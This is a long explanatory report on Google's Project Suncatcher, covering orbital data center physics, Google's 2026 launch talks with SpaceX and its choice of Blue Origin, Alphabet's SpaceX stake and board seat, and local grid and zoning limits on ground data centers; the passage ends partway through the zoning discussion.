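# Google's talks with SpaceX on launching orbital AI data centers

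## What an orbital data center is and why Google is studying one

An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry computer chips and do the work of a data center on the ground, drawing power from their own solar panels. Google is studying the idea under the name Project Suncatcher. In May 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was negotiating with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, to launch satellites for the project. By late November Google had flown a first test satellite on a SpaceX rocket and awarded its first dedicated heavy launch to a SpaceX competitor, Blue Origin. The first argument for orbital data centers is that solar panels in the right orbit collect several times as much sunlight as panels on the ground, and collect it almost continuously.

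A data center on the ground is a building full of networked computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. Its designers can count on grid power, active cooling, very fast links between machines and technicians who replace broken parts (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Infrastructure in Space*). In a data center for AI, accelerators do most of the computing. These are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than ordinary processors. Many companies use graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Training a large model can take ten thousand or more accelerators at once, and they exchange results constantly, so the network between the chips matters about as much as the chips.

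Some satellites already run AI on board. The European Space Agency's Φsat-1 used it to filter out cloudy pictures before sending the rest down. Suncatcher has the harder goal of providing general computing for users on Earth in competition with ordinary data centers. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, calculates that a satellite or group of satellites would need about 5,600 square meters of new solar panels and 2,500 square meters of radiators to deliver one megawatt to its chips and shed the heat. The total mass, including batteries and structure, would be between 34 and 59 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches the chips. Turyshev argues that strong sunlight is not enough, because power, cooling, links to the ground and working life all have to be good enough at the same time.

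### The November 2025 announcement

Google announced the project on November 4, 2025. In *Meet Project Suncatcher* (2025), Google called it a "research moonshot" and likened it to its earlier work on driverless cars and quantum computers. The next step was to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, built with Planet, a company that photographs the Earth from orbit. Planet said the satellites would test TPUs in space and show whether two spacecraft could fly in tandem with a fast data link between them.

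The long-term aim is much larger. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, the technical paper that Google released the same day, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) work backward from a future in which most AI computation happens in space. Their intermediate goal is a space system that performs roughly as well as a data center on the ground. They argue that demand is outpacing efficiency, since Google cut the energy used per query to its Gemini model by a factor of 33 in one year, yet use of AI grew faster still. The Sun gives off more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity generates in electricity. Google is also backing nuclear, fusion and geothermal projects on the ground, and orbit is its longest-term bet. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects orbital data centers to look like a normal way to build in "a decade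 or so", as quoted in isstracker.pl's *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*.

Google's researchers estimate that the plan depends on launch prices falling to about $200 per kilogram, which they think SpaceX's Starship rocket could make possible by the mid-2030s.

*Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025) makes a second argument, that computing in orbit would spare resources on Earth. The water savings would probably be small. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the AI strategy research group Forethought, estimates that even a hundredfold increase in American data center capacity would use a fairly small share of the country's water. Saving land is a better argument. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centers would cover 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometers, nearly all of it solar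 panels.

### An orbit that follows the Sun

Low Earth orbit covers altitudes up to about 2,000 kilometers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Space AI Infrastructure*, give a signal round trip of about 4 milliseconds to a satellite 600 kilometers overhead, compared with 240 milliseconds for geostationary orbit at 35,786 kilometers. The drawback is that a satellite in low orbit circles the planet about every hour and a half and, on most paths, spends up to 35 minutes of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Cooper and Nikas (2026), in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*, calculate that at 550 kilometers, a satellite in the worst-placed orbit of the kind they study, which passes over the noon and midnight sides of the Earth, is in shadow for about 3,260 hours a year, or 37% of the time.

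A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids most of this. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly swivels the plane of a tilted orbit around the planet's axis, at a rate that depends on the orbit's altitude and tilt. At 650 kilometers, the altitude in Google's design, an orbit inclined at about 98 degrees to the equator (so that it passes near the poles) swivels by just under one degree a day. That is one full turn a year, which matches the Sun's apparent motion around the Earth, so an orbit that starts out facing the Sun keeps facing it. The satellite travels along the line between day and night, where it is always dawn or dusk on the ground below.

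The match is imperfect because the Earth's axis is tilted. A satellite avoids the Earth's shadow throughout its orbit only if the Sun is at least an angle β above the orbital plane, where sin β = R/(R + h), R is the Earth's radius and h is the altitude. At 650 kilometers, β is about 65 degrees. In a perfectly aligned orbit, the Sun would be 90 degrees above the plane all year. The actual angle falls to about 59 degrees at one solstice, because the Earth's tilt reduces it by 23 degrees and the orbit's tilt past the pole reduces it by another 8. Cooper and Nikas find that a Suncatcher satellite would therefore pass through shadow on 87 days a year, for up to 20 minutes per orbit and 338 hours in total. It would be in sunlight about 96% of the time.

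A satellite above 1,400 kilometers can stay out of Earth's shadow completely, but radiation there is far worse and launching it takes more fuel. Google gives launch cost and signal delay as its reasons for choosing a lower orbit.

### How much more energy

Beals wrote that a solar panel in the right orbit can be "up to 8 times more productive than on earth". The paper compares it with a panel at mid-latitude and cites the US government's National Solar Radiation Database.

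Above the atmosphere, full sunlight delivers 1.361 kilowatts to each square meter that faces the Sun. Over a year of 8,766 hours that makes about 11,900 kilowatt-hours. Taking out the hours in shadow leaves about 11,500, or 31.4 a day. For the ground, Grand Valley State University's *Average Daily Sunlight for Selected Cities* offers a list of American averages. Read as kilowatt-hours per square meter per day, the usual unit for such lists, they give these ratios:

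| City | Sunlight on the ground (kWh/m² a day) | Sunlight in orbit, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.84 | 8.2 |
| East Lansing, Michigan | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Washington | 4.23 | 7.4 |
| Los Angeles | 5.62 | 5.6 |
| Phoenix | 6.58 | 4.8 |

So Google's figure is right for Boston but less suitable for the places where people build large solar farms. An annual map in the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Average Daily Solar Radiation Per Month*, based on an older version of the database that Google cites, shows values from 4.77 to 5.76 for south-facing panels tilted to suit their latitude. Those values imply a ratio between 5.5 and 6.6.

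Data from working solar farms support the same conclusion. A farm's capacity factor is the share of its rated output that it delivers over a year. The rating assumes sunlight of one kilowatt per square meter, roughly what reaches sea level on a clear day, so a capacity factor of 24% amounts to 5.8 hours of full sun a day. A panel in Google's orbit gets the equivalent of 31.4 hours, which exceeds 24 because sunlight is stronger there. In *Why we should train AI in space*, a white paper from the American startup Starcloud, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024) use 24% as the median for American farms and conclude that orbit yields over five times the energy. In northern Europe, where they put the capacity factor below 10%, the ratio would exceed 13. Forethought assumes a good site with a capacity factor of 28 to 32% and arrives at three to five times. For a company that can choose where to put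 its panels, four or five times is a fairer estimate than eight.

Even that number shrinks as the panels age, because radiation wears out solar cells. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells lose 8% of their output a year in orbit, which leaves about two thirds after five years. A satellite therefore needs about 50% more panels at launch to still produce enough power at the end. Much tougher cells exist, but they cost roughly a hundred times as much per watt.

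The steadiness of solar power in orbit may matter as much as the extra energy, because a data center runs day and night. In Forethought's model, a site that runs only on its own solar power needs 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries for every kilowatt of constant demand to get through nights and bad weather, and the batteries make up 69% of the cost of its power system. With a gas turbine as backup, it still needs about 12 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt. A satellite in Google's orbit needs batteries for at most 20 minutes without sunlight, or a third of a kilowatt-hour per kilowatt before any safety margin.

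### Beamed power, one large structure or many satellites

People have long wanted to use this sunlight. Isaac Asimov put a solar power station in space in a 1941 short story, and a 1968 article in *Science* set out a design that might work. In those schemes, a satellite collects the energy and beams it to Earth, which has remained the main difficulty. Google would instead use the power in orbit, so only data, such as questions and answers, would have to cross the atmosphere. This suits AI work that takes a lot of computing for each bit sent, but is much less suitable for work that moves large volumes of data to and from the ground. Turyshev treats the ratio of data to energy as one of the main tests of whether a job belongs in orbit.

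Feilden and colleagues proposed building a five-gigawatt orbital data center as a single structure, with a solar array about four kilometers on a side and containers of computers docked to a central spine. Their own assumptions about cell efficiency and spacing give about 4.3 gigawatts for an array of that size, so it would have to be somewhat larger. The containers would take fewer than 100 launches, the panels and radiators would take a similar number, and the parts would be assembled in orbit. The advantage of a single structure is that all the computers sit within a few hundred meters of one another and can communicate over ordinary optical fiber, as they do on the ground. Operators could also launch new containers to replace old ones.

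Google's researchers rejected this approach. A structure larger than any rocket needs people or robots to assemble it in space. It also has trouble dodging debris, and the extra mass needed to hold it together adds to the launch cost. The researchers prefer many smaller satellites, each with its own panels, chips and radiators, flying close together and linked by lasers. Their illustrative cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer. An operator can add satellites a few at a time, and the researchers think the dawn-dusk band has room for terawatts of computing. Wang and colleagues add that when debris or a solar storm knocks out one satellite, the operator can shift its work to the others and replace only that one.

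This choice makes networking harder, because lasers between moving spacecraft have to replace fiber and carry data far faster than today's commercial links between satellites. Google has in effect swapped a construction problem for a communications problem, which seems sensible for a company that builds networks and has never assembled anything in orbit. Starcloud has since moved in the same direction, asking the US Federal Communications Commission in February 2026 to approve up to 88,000 satellites in sun-synchronous orbits.

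### The rockets

Separate satellites also fit on rockets that already fly. For one or two of them the cheap way up is a rideshare launch, on which many customers' small satellites share a rocket and accept its schedule and destination. Planet (2026), for instance, booked 19 of its own satellites on a single SpaceX rideshare, Transporter-18, in the autumn of 2026. A full cluster calls for heavy-lift launches, on rockets that can carry tens of tonnes to low Earth orbit. Three rockets matter in what follows:

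- Falcon 9 is SpaceX's workhorse, with a first stage that lands and flies again; SpaceX assigned Transporter-18 a booster on its 25th flight, according to the company notice reprinted in *Start von SpaceX Falcon9 mit Transporter-18 Mission* (2026).
- Starship, also from SpaceX, is a much larger rocket meant to carry 150 to 200 tonnes and to be reusable in both stages.
- New Glenn, from Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin, carries 45 tonnes and has a reusable first stage, but throws away the upper one.

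The difference in size matters at the scale Google has in mind. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, near the low end of Turyshev's range, one gigawatt of computing would weigh 40,000 tonnes. Launching that would take about 270 Starship flights at 150 tonnes each, or nearly 900 New Glenn flights.

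## The May 2026 report of talks and what came of them

On Tuesday, May 12, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was in talks with SpaceX about a rocket-launch deal for its planned orbital data centers. The Greek newspaper To Vima also carried the story. Only two facts in it were not already public, and both came from people the Journal did not name. People familiar with the discussions described the talks with SpaceX, but only one of them said that Google was also discussing a possible deal with other launch companies.

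| Claim | The Journal's source | New on May 12? |
|---|---|---|
| Google is negotiating a launch deal with SpaceX | People familiar with the discussions | Yes |
| Google is also talking to other launch companies | One of those people | Yes |
| Google and Planet plan to launch prototype satellites by 2027 | Google's announcement of November 2025 | No |
| Google owns 6.1% of SpaceX | A regulatory filing | No |
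| SpaceX wants to launch up to a million satellites for orbital data centers | SpaceX's application to a federal regulator | No |
| The AI company Anthropic is interested in working with SpaceX on orbital data centers | A deal the two companies announced the week before | No |

The claim about other launch companies was the least well sourced, but it proved more important because Google gave its first dedicated heavy launch to Blue Origin in November.

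The Journal also quoted a November 2025 Fox News interview in which Sundar Pichai said Google would begin by putting "tiny racks of machines" in satellites, then test them and scale up. In the same interview, he predicted that orbit would be "a more normal way to build data centers" in a decade or so. That timing roughly matches the researchers' estimate of when launch prices could be low enough.

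The Journal did not report how much launch capacity the talks with SpaceX covered. The plan ranges from a few tiny racks, which fit in a corner of a shared rocket, to a gigawatt of computing, which would fill hundreds of large rockets.

### What Google confirmed and what nobody disclosed

Google confirmed both new claims the same day. The first Reuters story on the talks, by Babu, had no comment from either company. Babu and Singh (2026) reported later that day, in *Google in talks with SpaceX for Suncatcher orbital data center project*, that Google had acknowledged discussions with SpaceX and others. McLaughlin (2026), in *Google in Talks With SpaceX, Others About Future Launches for Project Suncatcher*, quotes a Google spokesperson's email to The Epoch Times: "We have been in discussions with SpaceX and others regarding future Suncatcher launches."

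That confirmed the Journal's reporting, based on unnamed sources, that the talks had taken place and that SpaceX was not the only company involved. But "in discussions" could mean anything from a first meeting to a draft contract, and Google did not name the other companies.

SpaceX did not respond to the Journal, Reuters or McLaughlin. The closest thing to a statement of its position is a post Musk wrote on X six days earlier about leasing computing power to AI companies. He mentioned in passing that SpaceX launches hundreds of satellites for competitors "with fair terms and pricing". The post was not about Google, but it suggests that SpaceX had no objection in principle to launching a rival's satellites.

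Neither company disclosed the terms under discussion:

- The price. SpaceX's standard rideshare price in February 2026 was $7,000 per kilogram, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly in talks with SpaceX to launch its orbital data centers*. The same article gives about $3,400 as the best case for a customer who fills a whole rocket. Google's researchers are counting on about $200.
- The rocket. Falcon 9 flew about three times a week in 2025. Starship had not flown since that October when The Space Review's *The great launch constraint* appeared in late April.
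- The number of satellites and their launch dates. Google had announced these only for the prototypes.

SpaceX sells rideshare places at published prices, which leaves little to negotiate, so the talks were probably about larger flights. Even those would have been for testing, because the 2026 price per kilogram for a whole rocket was about 17 times the target that Google's researchers set for large-scale use.

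### What Google wanted to buy

Some outlets misreported the story as a plan for the two companies to build data centers together. Roya News used the headline *Talks Between Google and SpaceX to Build Orbital Data Centers in Space* (2026). Bisnow's *Google, SpaceX In Talks To Launch Orbital Data Centers* mentioned "a potential data center partnership" before it described the launch deal. The Journal may have encouraged the mistake by writing that a deal would put the companies "in partnership", although it added that they were preparing to compete.

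The talks concerned a much narrower transaction, a launch contract in which SpaceX would have provided only transport. Under such a contract, the customer supplies a finished satellite and the rocket company carries it to an agreed orbit. The customer operates the satellite once it separates from the rocket.

Two other deals help explain the confusion. In the week before the Journal's story, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing power of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, and expressed interest in developing several gigawatts of orbital capacity with SpaceX. That comes closer to building data centers together, but Google was not involved. In June, SpaceX disclosed that Google would pay it $920 million a month until mid-2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). The payments are for the use of Nvidia chips on the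 ground.

A joint project would have given Google and SpaceX a shared interest in one fleet of satellites, while a launch contract would have left them as competitors, with Google depending on SpaceX to get its satellites into orbit.

### Why Google talked to several rocket companies

SpaceX's launch record made it the obvious supplier. It made 165 launches in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined by Tom's Hardware's count. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, analyzing SpaceX's prospectus, wrote that the company carried more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit that year. *SpaceX IPO* (Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor, 2026), a study for the consultancy Analysys Mason, concluded in June that satellite operators were becoming more dependent on SpaceX and that new competitors faced rising barriers.

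Many of those launches, however, carried SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites, so the totals overstate the capacity available to other customers. In March 2026 Stephanie Bednarek, SpaceX's vice president for commercial sales, told a satellite conference that the company's launch schedule was "packed" for 2026, 2027 and 2028. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, expected Falcon 9 launches to fall to about 140 or 145 in 2026 and described SpaceX as its own largest source of demand. The Space Review, which reported both remarks, expected Starship to add little capacity for outside customers at first, because SpaceX would use it mainly for Starlink, its own orbital data centers and NASA's Moon program.

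In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, SpaceX warned that it might "prioritize our own launch payloads" over those of outside customers to reach its goals for computing in orbit, according to Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing*. Google had particular reason to worry because, unlike most satellite operators, it would be waiting behind satellites built to compete with its own project, Suncatcher.

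Baiju Bhatt, founder of the orbital data center startup Cowboy Space, similarly predicted in the week of the Journal's report that launches would remain very scarce for three or four years and that rocket companies would concentrate on their own payloads. Cowboy Space had just raised $275 million, partly to build its own rockets. Bhatt therefore had an interest in predicting a shortage, so his prediction is weaker evidence than SpaceX's warning to its investors.

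Talking to several launch companies also gives Google alternatives if one company's rocket is grounded. When a rocket fails, its operator usually stops flying that model while engineers look for the cause, and in the spring of 2026 several models were out of service at once. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan had not flown since a booster problem in February. Japan's H3 had been idle since December, when its satellite fell off during the flight. India's PSLV had failed twice in a row. On April 19 Blue Origin's New Glenn landed a reused first stage, but an upper-stage engine produced too little thrust and left a communications satellite too low to be saved.

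Spreading orders over several rockets helps only if they don't all fail together, as Amazon's experience shows. It had booked both Vulcan and New Glenn for Leo, its satellite internet network. US regulators required half of the 3,200 Leo satellites to be in orbit by July 2026. By late April Amazon had launched 270, about a sixth of the 1,600 it needed, and it had already asked the regulators for more time.

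Competing offers can also help a buyer get a better price, but SpaceX started from a strong position. It could use any launch Google did not buy to carry Starlink satellites, so it had little need to discount. Google's stake in SpaceX gave it little control over the price, since Musk held 85% of the votes, according to the prospectus (Fortune, 2026). Google's researchers had also based their price forecast on Starship, so dropping SpaceX altogether would put the long-term plan at risk.

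Google also had some advantages. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public on the strength of orbital data centers, which nobody had shown to work commercially. A launch order from Google would have been evidence that others believed in the technology too, and would have been most useful to SpaceX before the listing. Google could also wait, an advantage that would outlast the listing. It wanted to test a few satellites before building many, so it did not have to compete for a launch in the crowded years up to 2028. The flight it eventually bought from Blue Origin is due in the first quarter of 2029, just after the period Bednarek described.

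Blue Origin probably had more reason than SpaceX to offer good terms. It needed outside customers to build up its launch business, and by November it also had to recover from an explosion on its launch pad. But Bisnow reports that Blue Origin has its own plan, Project Sunrise, for 51,600 satellites that would work as a single data center. Google would therefore be paying a competitor whichever company it chose. Negotiating with both at least meant that neither could assume it would get the order.

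### From May to December 2026

Events after the Journal's report moved quickly:

- May 12: Google confirms that it has discussed future launches with SpaceX and others.
- May 20: SpaceX makes its prospectus public.
- May 28: a New Glenn explodes on its launch pad in Florida. Ars Technica's *Rocket Report* (2026) relays Blue Origin's aim of flying again by the end of the year and doubts that it will manage it.
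- June 5: SpaceX discloses the contract to supply Google with computing power.
- September 24: Google announces a launch date for its first prototype, according to The News International's *Google's AI Satellite Prototype Launches on SpaceX October 1* (2026).
- October 1: SpaceX launches the prototype on Transporter-18, a rideshare with 130 payloads on board by the count in Wall (2026), in *Watch SpaceX launch Google AI satellite, 129 other payloads to orbit today*.
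- November 19: Blue Origin announces that Google has chosen New Glenn for a dedicated launch in early 2029, as told in Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026).

By early December 2026, neither Google nor SpaceX had announced a larger launch contract. The October flight is the only Suncatcher launch that SpaceX is publicly known to have sold.

It is unclear whether even that flight came out of the talks. Google may have booked it separately, or left the booking to Planet, which had satellites on the same rocket. The choice of New Glenn also does not prove that the negotiations with SpaceX failed. Companies rarely announce that talks have ended, and Beals (2026), in *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, calls the 2029 mission the project's first heavy-lift launch, so SpaceX could still win a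 later one.

Google has announced one launch on New Glenn and will have to share the rocket with a much bigger customer. On December 3, Amazon ordered 120 New Glenn launches to build and maintain Leo, according to Wall (2026) in *Rocket megadeal*.

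## Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and the contracts between the companies

When Google discussed launches with SpaceX in May 2026, the two companies had had financial ties for eleven years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is one of SpaceX's largest outside shareholders, and a Google executive sits on SpaceX's board. In June, Google also became one of SpaceX's largest customers for computing on the ground. Alphabet's shareholding is too small to explain much of why Google talked to SpaceX about launches.

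### From 7.5% to about 4%

Google put $900 million into SpaceX in 2015, according to Reuters' *Alphabet’s SpaceX bet grows 100-fold over a decade to US$94 billion* (2026). The fund manager Fidelity joined the same $1 billion round, and SpaceX said the two would together own just under 10% of it. The company planned to spend the money on space transport, reusable rockets and satellite manufacturing. SentiSense's *Alphabet's $94 B SpaceX Stake Swells, Fueling $112 B Reported Profit* puts SpaceX's value then at $12 billion, which would make Google's share about 7.5%.

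For the next decade, outsiders had to guess at the size of the stake because Google has a policy of not commenting on individual private holdings (Fortune, 2025). In early 2025, Alphabet reported an $8 billion gain on an unnamed company, which investors widely took to be SpaceX.

Google held 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to a SpaceX filing in Alaska, where companies must report every owner of 5% or more. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) reported the filing, which is almost certainly the "regulatory filing" that The Wall Street Journal cited in May for its figure of 6.1%.

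By then the number was out of date. In February 2026 SpaceX had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, with new shares. It also granted Musk 1.3 billion shares that he can vote immediately but will keep only if SpaceX meets very ambitious targets. In June it sold more than 555 million shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of its prospectus before the listing that month, gives totals of 12.5 billion shares before the sale and 13.1 billion after it. Alphabet held 551.2 million shares on June 30. If it held the same number in May, it owned about 4.4% of SpaceX when the Journal's story appeared, and 4.2% after the listing. Tolomia (2026) still reported a stake of roughly 6% in late July.

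Alphabet's share of the votes is even smaller than its stake. SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten, and Musk owns more than 90% of Class B. Alphabet's shares are Class A, the only class that trades on the stock exchange. Alphabet has about 0.9% of the votes, while Musk has more than 80%. Before the listing, CII (2026), an association of large investors that includes public pension funds, objected that SpaceX's rules would leave Class A shareholders in a weak position.

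Alphabet did not reduce its SpaceX holding after the listing. It owned 555 million shares at the end of September, slightly more than in June, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Alphabet三季度13F证券资产约883.46亿美元，SpaceX居持仓首位* (2026). Alphabet also owns shares in Planet, Google's partner on the Suncatcher prototypes.

### What the stake is worth

News coverage in May used two valuations of SpaceX, $1.25 trillion from the xAI deal and $1.75 trillion for the planned listing. A 6.1% stake would be worth about $76 billion at the first and $107 billion at the second. Both figures overstate the value of Alphabet's stake, because the percentage dates from before the xAI deal and the valuations include xAI.

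The deal valued SpaceX itself at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so Google's 6.1% of the old company was worth about $61 billion. At the offering price of $135 a share, which put the whole company at nearly $1.8 trillion, Alphabet's shares were worth $74 billion. Since then the value has moved with the market:

| Date in 2026 | Price per share | Alphabet's shares | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, offering price | $135.00 | 551 million | $74 billion |
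| June 30 | $170.86 | 551 million | $94 billion |
| September 30 | $150.86 | 555 million | $84 billion |
| October 28 | $145.23 | 555 million | $81 billion |

Even at the October price, the stake is worth about 90 times what Google paid.

Alphabet has to revalue the stake every quarter, and the changes count toward its reported profit even if it sells no shares. In the third quarter it reported a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, attributed the loss mainly to SpaceX (Ehsan, 2026, *Alphabet’s SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings*).

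Alphabet (2026) reports that it could not freely sell its SpaceX shares at the end of June. Short-term restrictions applied to $80 billion of the shares, and restrictions on the other $14.1 billion last through the third quarter of 2027. Starting six months after the listing, a 2020 agreement allows early investors, including Google, to ask SpaceX to register their shares for public sale. They need the support of holders of a majority of the shares that the agreement covers.

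### Don Harrison's seat on the board

Don Harrison, Google's president of global partnerships and corporate development, joined SpaceX's board in February 2015, soon after the investment. Since the listing, his seat has depended on Musk rather than Google, because Harrison is one of five directors whom the Class B shareholders elect and can remove at any time without giving a reason.

His position is awkward because his employer is a shareholder, customer, supplier and competitor of the company he helps oversee. Several sets of rules apply to his position.

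SpaceX is a Texas corporation. Under Texas law, a director's interest in a contract does not by itself make the contract invalid. The contract can stand if either the directors with no interest in it or the shareholders approve it with full knowledge of the facts, or if it is fair to the company.

SpaceX's own policy also requires the board's audit committee to review deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director, or an owner of more than 5% of any class of shares, has a material interest. A large launch contract with Google would probably need the committee's approval. Harrison is not on the committee, whose first two members are the venture capitalists Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson. Alphabet holds about 7% of the Class A shares, which seems to bring it under the policy in its own right, although SpaceX's prospectus names only Musk under the heading for 5% shareholders.

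SpaceX's board classified Harrison as an independent director under the rules of Nasdaq, where SpaceX is listed. The board noted that business between Google and SpaceX had not exceeded 5% of either company's revenue (or $200,000, if that was more) in any of the past three financial years.

That will be hard to repeat, because Google's new computing contract is worth $11 billion a year. Fortune (2026) estimates that this contract and a similar one with Anthropic could together bring SpaceX about $26 billion a year, more than its 2025 revenue. Google's payments alone would therefore exceed 40% of that year's revenue. Losing the "independent" label would have little practical effect, though, because Nasdaq does not require a majority of independent directors at a company that one shareholder controls.

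A director who learns of a business opportunity in the company's line of business must normally offer it to the company first. SpaceX's charter waives this duty for certain opportunities, unless they reach the director expressly and solely because of the board seat. Harrison can therefore work on orbital computing deals for Google without first offering them to SpaceX, but the waiver does not entitle him to pass SpaceX's confidential plans to Google.

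American antitrust law is stricter. Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions where the competing sales are small. Google and SpaceX both sell AI models now that SpaceX owns xAI, so they compete even if they never run rival data centers in orbit. Whether the law applies to Harrison depends partly on whether he is an officer of Google, which here means someone the board elects or appoints. Google faced a similar problem in 2009, when Eric Schmidt, then its chief executive, left Apple's board after Google had moved into mobile phones.

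### The cloud and computing contracts

Google was the supplier in the first large commercial deal between the companies. In May 2021, SpaceX agreed to put Starlink ground stations at Google's data centers, beginning with one in New Albany, Ohio. The stations connect the satellites to Google's private fiber network, so businesses in remote places can reach Google's cloud services without their own cable.

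In June 2026 the roles were reversed. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, with the processors and memory that go with them, in SpaceX's data centers on the ground. The full price of $920 million a month applies from October 2026 through June 2029. Over 33 months that comes to $30.4 billion. (The $38.7 billion in The Straits Times' headline is presumably in Singapore dollars.)

Google's price works out to about $8,400 per chip per month, or $11.50 an hour. That is more than twice what Anthropic pays, which is about $3,800 per chip per month on Fortune's figures. Google may be getting newer hardware, which would explain at least part of the difference.

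The commitment is much weaker than the total suggests. Dallas Express describes the exit terms:

- SpaceX had to deliver the chips by September 30, 2026. If it missed that date by more than a month, Google could cancel, or accept fewer chips for a lower fee.
- After December 31, 2026, either company can leave with 90 days' notice.

If Google gave notice on the first day of 2027, it would have paid for about six months, or $5.5 billion. The newsletter article *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026) also argues that the terms require less than the reported $30 billion. SpaceX could also use the exit clause to take the chips back for its own AI work at equally short notice.

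Google described the deal as a short-term bridge, needed because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for business AI agents, had been unexpectedly strong, according to Particle News. The explanation is plausible, since Google designs its own chips and would have little reason to rent Nvidia's from a competitor if it had enough computing power. Alphabet was already building fast, and its $51.4 billion of capital spending in the third quarter left it with a negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. But new data centers take years to build, and SpaceX had spare capacity in finished ones. Google also keeps ownership of its models and data, which reduces the risk of running them on a rival's machines.

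### Whether the stake explains the talks

As a shareholder, Alphabet gets back a small part of whatever Google pays SpaceX. Suppose Google buys a launch for $100 million and SpaceX makes a $20 million profit. Alphabet's 4.2% share of that profit is $840,000, less than 1% of the price. Even if the whole payment were profit, its share would be only $4.2 million. A competing rocket company could offset this benefit by charging slightly less.

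A better argument is that Alphabet could have gained from a Google launch order before the listing, because the order could have lifted SpaceX's share price. At October's price, a 1% rise adds about $800 million to the value of Alphabet's stake, far more than the profit on any single launch. But no launch contract was announced, and the restrictions on selling meant that Alphabet could not have sold shares quickly to profit from a brief rise.

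The computing contract would have been a much better way for Google to support SpaceX's share price, because Google signed it a week before trading began and promised SpaceX $11 billion a year. But a shortage of chips is enough to explain the contract, and a buyer that cared mainly about the share price would probably not have insisted on being able to leave after six months.

SpaceX dominates the launch market, so Google would have had to talk to it even without owning shares. Amazon, for example, has bought Falcon 9 launches even though it has no comparable stake in SpaceX and its Leo network competes directly with Starlink. Google's stake and Harrison's seat may have made the conversation easier to start.

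The shares are more valuable to Alphabet as a hedge. If SpaceX's own orbital data centers succeed and Suncatcher fails, Alphabet will still own about 4% of SpaceX. That benefit does not depend on whose rockets Google uses, so it gives Google no reason to prefer SpaceX for launches.

Consistent with this reading, Google later picked Blue Origin for its first dedicated heavy launch, giving up the small return that a SpaceX launch would have brought Alphabet. SpaceX may have offered worse terms or had no suitable flight, but in any case Alphabet's eleven years as a shareholder did not determine Google's choice.

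## Local opposition and grid limits facing data centers on Earth

A new data center takes years because, besides constructing it, the developer needs a large piece of land, permission to build and, at the biggest sites, about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. Neighbors, courts and utilities can each delay a project for months or stop it.

### Land, permission and power

The order varies from state to state, and developers usually work on several of these steps at once:

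1. The developer buys, or takes an option on, a few hundred acres, preferably near high-voltage power lines. Officials and landowners often sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents may not know which company will use the site.
2. The local government checks its zoning, the rules on what owners may build where. If the rules already allow data centers on the site, officials only have to compare the plans with the rules. Otherwise the council must vote to rezone the land, and it can refuse.
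3. The city or the state reviews the likely effects on water, wetlands, noise and so on. Opponents can sue if they think the review was too thin.
4. The utility carries out a grid connection study. Its engineers model the network with the new load attached, including on days of very high demand and after a line or power plant has failed. The results show which substations, lines and power plants the grid would need.
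5. The utility and the data center's owner sign a contract that settles who pays for the additions. State regulators may have to approve it.
6. The utility builds the substations and lines. New power plants need connection studies of their own, so a data center that depends on them may have to wait for those too.

Opponents have the most power when a project needs a rezoning vote, because council members can reject it and must face the same voters at the next election. Fortune (2026) describes a project in Matthews, North Carolina, that would have funded half the city's budget. The mayor said messages from residents were "999 to one against" and told the developers they faced unanimous defeat. The developers then took the project off the agenda.

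Opponents have far fewer grounds to block a data center that already fits the zoning. *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport* (Smotrich-Barr, 2026) reports that local zoning boards in Michigan have to approve any project that meets the rules.

Utilities have difficulty adding electricity supply and power lines fast enough. The US Department of Energy expects electricity demand to double by 2050 as AI expands and manufacturing returns to the country, according to McLaughlin. Utilities also take a financial risk when they build for one very large customer. If that customer uses less power than it promised, or never opens, other customers may have to pay for the equipment. Minnesota has a law to keep existing customers from paying to connect very large users, according to Power Magazine's *Google Data Center in Minnesota Would Be Powered by Wind, Energy Storage*.

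### Four contested Google projects

In Indianapolis, Google needed the council to rezone 468 acres of farmland for a data center. City staff recommended approval if local utilities could meet the site's needs, including 2 to 3 million gallons of water a day (Axios, *Google pulls data center project amid opposition*, 2025). Residents complained about water and power use, flooding, constant noise and possible tax exemptions. They also objected to developers using nondisclosure agreements to keep information secret, according to WRTV's *Google withdraws rezoning petition for proposed data center in Franklin Township*. Most councilors publicly opposed the plan before the vote. On September 22, 2025, a lawyer for Google told the council that the company was withdrawing the plan, Mirror Indy reported.

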